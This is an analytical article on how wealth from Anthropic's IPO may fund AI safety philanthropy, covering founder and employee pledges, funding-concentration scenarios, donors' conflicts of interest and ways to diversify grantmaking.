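The employee figures are an estimate by the news site TechCrunch, which Canelakes reports at a price of $95. The four rows add up to about 18% of the company, close to the 20% given in The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’*.

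The pledge by Anthropic's seven founders to give away 80% of their stakes is worth about $112 billion at the company's offer price, about three times the $37.8 billion that Transformer estimated in March. Transformer assumed that each founder owned 1.8% of a company worth $380 billion, which put each pledge at about $5.4 billion. The company's prospectus later gave the founders' actual holdings, which total about 1.69 billion shares, according to *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* (Sataua, 2026). The $112 billion figure is 80% of those shares at $83 each. The pledge grew less than Anthropic's value, which had roughly quadrupled by then, because the founders own only about 10% of the company, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut* (2026), instead of the 12.6% that Transformer assumed.

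The prospectus calls the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and leaves the timing and recipients open. The philanthropy historian Benjamin Soskis thinks few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe", according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

The employees' money should move sooner. Anthropic adds three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee pledges, and one for every share from a newer employee. An early employee who pledges $1 million therefore sends $4 million to charity. TechCrunch's figures imply an average match of about 2.3 to one, so longer-serving staff must have pledged about two-thirds of the shares. They probably have closer ties to effective altruism than recent recruits do, and if so, the match will give the network's preferences more weight.

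Some of the employees' shares may take years to reach working charities. Many employees use donor-advised funds, accounts that let a donor take the tax deduction now and pick the charities later. These funds don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year.

Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity charity SecureBio, concluded from the delay that if a lot of money is coming next year, a smaller donor's dollar does more good this year. His own charity would benefit if donors agreed with him, but his reasoning holds for any project that may run out of money before May.

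### How much of it will go to AI safety?

The largest forecasts cover giving to all charitable causes. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving told Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan points out that this is a modelled projection and depends on both OpenAI and Anthropic listing their shares. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had already published a similar estimate of at least $37 billion a year.

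Nobody knows what share of that will go to AI safety. Americans gave $617 billion to charity in 2025, while the main AI safety funders gave $566 million, some of it from outside the United States. That is about 0.09% of the American total, and the same share of $40 billion would be $37 million a year. If the new donors instead put about a quarter of their money into AI, as the effective giving organisations that Moore surveyed did, the field would get $10 billion a year.

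Anthropic's founders and staff will probably give a much larger share to AI safety than the average American does, but they have other interests too. The US Treasury Secretary said that at least one co-founder would soon donate to Trump Accounts, a savings programme for children. Dario Amodei first described the founders' pledge in a January essay that was partly about inequality, in which he worried that wealth could become concentrated enough to "break society".

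The company's own gifts so far don't help predict large safety grants either, because none of them fits the definition of AI safety philanthropy. It has promised $400 million: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for fellows who help non-profits use AI, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco.

The same may be true of the Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says that the company does its safety research in-house because the work also has commercial value. Its main example of what the fund might do is help workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Anthropic may give the fund another 2% of its shares each time the company's value rises by half, but a bigger fund won't necessarily mean more money for AI safety.

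### Two ways the money could flow

Suppose new donors give AI safety $2 billion a year, which is 5% of Berger's forecast, and existing funders keep giving what Manifund expects for 2026. In the first scenario, the new donors follow the advice of existing organisations, with Coefficient Giving directing $1.5 billion and Longview $500 million. In the second, they set up four institutions that give $500 million each. In the third, shown in the last column, they all give through one new institution.

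| | 2026, expected | Through Coefficient Giving and Longview | Four new institutions | One new institution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total ($ million) | 1,852 | 3,852 | 3,852 | 3,852 |
| Coefficient Giving's share | 54% | 65% | 26% | 26% |
| Largest funder's share | 54% | 65% | 26% | 52% |
| HHI | about 3,300 | about 4,600 | about 1,400 | about 3,500 |

With four new institutions, the HHI would fall below the regulators' threshold of 1,800. With one, a new dominant funder would replace the current one, and the field would be about as concentrated as before. Coefficient Giving would still direct more than half of the total if it directed at least 47% of the new money.

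The table groups the money by who chooses the grants. If it were grouped by donor instead, the Moskovitz-Tuna fortune would account for about 27% in all three scenarios, down from 56% in 2026. So even if all the new donors gave through Coefficient Giving, a crash in one family's wealth would hurt the field much less than it would today. But an applicant whom Coefficient Giving's staff disliked would be worse off than today.

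Several things point towards further concentration. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), works at Anthropic. Coefficient Giving also offers funds that anyone giving over $250,000 a year can join, which would suit an engineer with a few million dollars and little free time. The shortage of experienced grantmakers makes it hard to start a rival funder.

Berger doesn't expect the first scenario. In July he said there was plenty of room for other organisations and that he didn't expect his own, Coefficient Giving, to "play an overwhelmingly dominant role". He had reason to play down his power, but he forecasts $40 billion a year for all causes, and Coefficient Giving could hardly dominate that. It could still dominate AI safety, a much smaller field.

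Transformer, which Coefficient Giving funds, expected Longview, the Astralis Foundation and the Effective Institutions Project to benefit as well. Astralis probably won't, because it refuses money from AI companies' employees. That protects its independence but leaves more of the employees' money for advisers without such a rule, including Coefficient Giving.

All of these scenarios could send more money to the EA network. Laura McGarry, a fundraising consultant, says in The New Indian Express' *From Carnegie to Claude* that charities which already know the newly rich are best placed to benefit. In AI safety, those are mostly groups whose staff go to the same conferences as Anthropic's employees. Funding could therefore become much less concentrated among donors but more concentrated among recipients.

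### Would new funders think differently?

Four new institutions would need many grantmakers. If each grantmaker distributed $30 million a year, it would take about 67 of them to distribute $2 billion in a year, and there may be only 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers in the world today. The new funders would have to hire away most of Coefficient Giving's staff or train people who have never done the job.

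If new donors hire from the same network, applicants would still gain some protection when the obstacle is one donor's reputation, finances or patience. Lightcone lost Good Ventures' support even though most of the relevant staff wanted to keep funding LessWrong. If two of those employees had worked for a different billionaire, Lightcone might have kept its grant.

Having more donors helps much less against a mistake that every grantmaker shares. Hiring a few grantmakers from academic computer science or from engineering industries with long experience of accidents would help more, though the new hires would make more beginner's mistakes at first.

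Funders could check how independent they are of each other by comparing their decisions. If Coefficient Giving and a new foundation considered the same 200 applicants and agreed on 190, the new foundation would be adding little independent judgment. They should both reject bad proposals, though, so the comparison is informative mainly for proposals on which experienced reviewers disagree.

### Donors who own shares in the companies under study

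If an evaluator finds a serious danger in Anthropic's next model, the people who might fund that evaluator could lose billions of dollars. A 1% fall in Anthropic's share price from $87.64 cuts the value of the founders' pledge by about $1.2 billion, which is more than Manifund expects Coefficient Giving to spend on AI safety in 2026.

This problem has already come up in Anthropic's safety policy, which recommends independent reviews of a developer's safety claims and requires reviewers to have no financial interest in Anthropic. Karnofsky, who led work on the current version, has acknowledged that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviews. A reviewer could meet the requirement and still depend on donations from people who own Anthropic shares.

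A donor's conflict of interest depends partly on whether she still owns shares in the AI company. An employee who has sold all her shares and moved the cash into a donor-advised fund no longer loses money if a reviewer embarrasses the company, although she may still dislike the criticism. A non-profit that keeps donated shares acquires a financial interest of its own, so reviewers should sell such shares immediately or refuse them.

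Critics of the industry think the bias has already begun. Holly Elmore, who runs the protest group PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of declining to fund her "because they serve Anthropic's interests". The rejection alone doesn't show that, because a grantmaker with no AI shares might also have turned her down if it doubted that protests work. There would be stronger evidence of bias if donors with AI shares consistently avoided groups that want to slow the companies down, while donors without shares funded those groups.

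Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna no longer get richer when Anthropic's share price rises, because a non-profit, which their spokesperson didn't name, now holds their stake. Forbes India valued the stake at $500 million in November 2025. Anthropic has roughly quadrupled in value since February, so the stake may well be worth $2 billion now, unless the non-profit has sold shares. That would cover about two years of Coefficient Giving's current AI budget.

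The transfer deals with personal greed but leaves a subtler incentive, because if the money ends up in grants, Coefficient Giving's staff will have more to give away when Anthropic does well. Most people would find the chance to fund twice as many malaria nets harder to resist than a bribe.

Charities that hold Anthropic shares also get little say in the company. Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). The Public Benefit Fund's shares carry no vote, as Zvi Mowshowitz explains in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* on his blog, thezvi. Employees who pledge shares to charity, by contrast, receive special votes roughly in proportion to what they pledge.

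The founders also keep control. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders has 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a founder could give away 98% of their shares and still help cast those votes. A trust whose members have no financial stake partly checks the founders' power by choosing most of the board. But founders who gave away their shares would still be insiders with something to lose from criticism of Anthropic.

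The OpenAI Foundation has an even closer tie to the company its grantees might study, because it controls OpenAI and owns 26% of it, a stake worth about $130 billion in late 2025. Manifund expects the foundation to give $250 million this year, about 0.2% of that. If it spent 1% of the stake's value each year on what it calls "AI resilience", and all of that counted as AI safety, it would give $1.3 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving's expected total for 2026.

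If a laboratory took this money and then reported that an OpenAI model was dangerous, it would be criticising a company that its donor runs. Without a public list of the foundation's AI grants, outsiders can't check whether it has funded anyone likely to make such a report. The foundation could reassure them by publishing the list, paying grantees several years in advance and giving up any right to see results before publication.

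OpenAI could also let someone else choose who receives its money. It has committed $7.5 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project. Researchers funded this way have less reason to worry about annoying OpenAI, although the institute might want to stay on good terms with a company whose models it tests.

Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund would raise the same questions if it ever paid for safety research outside Anthropic. Because the fund is a limited liability company and not a foundation, it doesn't have to pay out a minimum each year or file public tax returns. Sarah Wolfolds, who studies non-profits at Cornell, says this structure keeps decisions with Anthropic and makes transparency voluntary.

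One advantage of donors holding much of their wealth in AI shares is that the shares will probably be worth most if AI systems become very powerful, which is also when safety research matters most. If progress stalls and the shares collapse, the field will need less money. But the shares could also crash because an AI system caused a disaster, and then funding would shrink just as demand for safety research rose. Donors can guard against this by selling some shares while the price is high and putting the proceeds into less volatile investments.

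### What would reduce the concentration?

Several large funders could emerge if donors with a few billion dollars each hired a small team now and let it grow. The main drawback is the time this would take. Lewars, who advises donors, argues that a grantmaker can at most double its giving each year. At that rate, a funder that gave $20 million in 2027 wouldn't pass $1 billion a year until 2033.

The rule looks too strict. Manifund expects Coefficient Giving's AI giving to grow about 2.4 times in 2026, and Longview's and Macroscopic's more than three times, although the last two figures are targets. A funder can grow faster by making larger grants, as Coefficient Giving did with its $160 million for Resolution. But larger grants don't help the hundreds of small applicants who need somebody to read their proposals, so Lewars may be closer to right about the number of grants than about the total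 dollars. He would presumably benefit from having more independent donors to advise.

Matching pledges like the Survival and Flourishing Fund's give groups a reason to find new supporters and give those supporters a reason to donate. But fundraising for a match takes staff time, and a good project can miss out on money because its founder is bad at fundraising. A match also diversifies funding only if the new donors decide independently of the matching funder. If Coefficient Giving matched gifts from donors it advised, the grantee would have more than one donor but would still depend on the judgment of the same people.

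A cap on one donor's share of a budget, like GiveWell's 20% limit, is easier for a famous charity with many donors to meet than for a new laboratory. Suppose a laboratory needs $10 million and has $2 million from donors other than its main funder. If no donor may provide more than half of its budget, the main funder can add only $2 million, leaving the laboratory with $4 million.

Capping Coefficient Giving's share of every grantee's income at half would have been very damaging in 2025. The other main funders gave $157 million in total, so Coefficient Giving could have given at most $157 million of its $409 million, unless grantees had enough income from outside these funders. In 2026 the others expect to give $852 million, and the same cap would cut Coefficient Giving's $1 billion by as little as 15% if the other money went to the same groups. A cap is therefore a reasonable goal for established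 organisations once there are more donors, but a bad rule for new ones.

**Open calls** help people who don't know a grantmaker, and Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have both used them. The drawback is mostly the time it takes to read applications, which is why Coefficient Giving closed one of its calls in 2026. One person would need about a year and a half to judge 1,000 proposals at three hours each. Open calls can widen the set of recipients, but the same funder still decides who gets the money.

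**Shared grant rounds.** Lightcone Commons supplies the evaluators, so a newly rich engineer can take part without hiring anyone. This is one of the cheapest ways to bring in donors who might otherwise leave their money unspent for years. But each donor who joins gives the evaluators more power. That isn't much of a worry while the scheme handles about 2% of the money expected in 2026, but its organisers would have to consider it if the scheme grew to $1 billion.

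**Public money** can pay for research that no AI shareholder wants to fund, and government budgets don't automatically fall when Anthropic's share price does. Canada and Germany are already supporting LawZero on a scale that few private donors could match. Taxpayers bear the cost, and grantees face slower decisions and changes of government. American researchers would be unwise to rely on federal funding from the current administration, which uses "effective altruism" as an insult.

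Some public programmes also draw on the philanthropists' money. Open Philanthropy supplied a quarter of the funding for the US National Science Foundation's AI safety programme.
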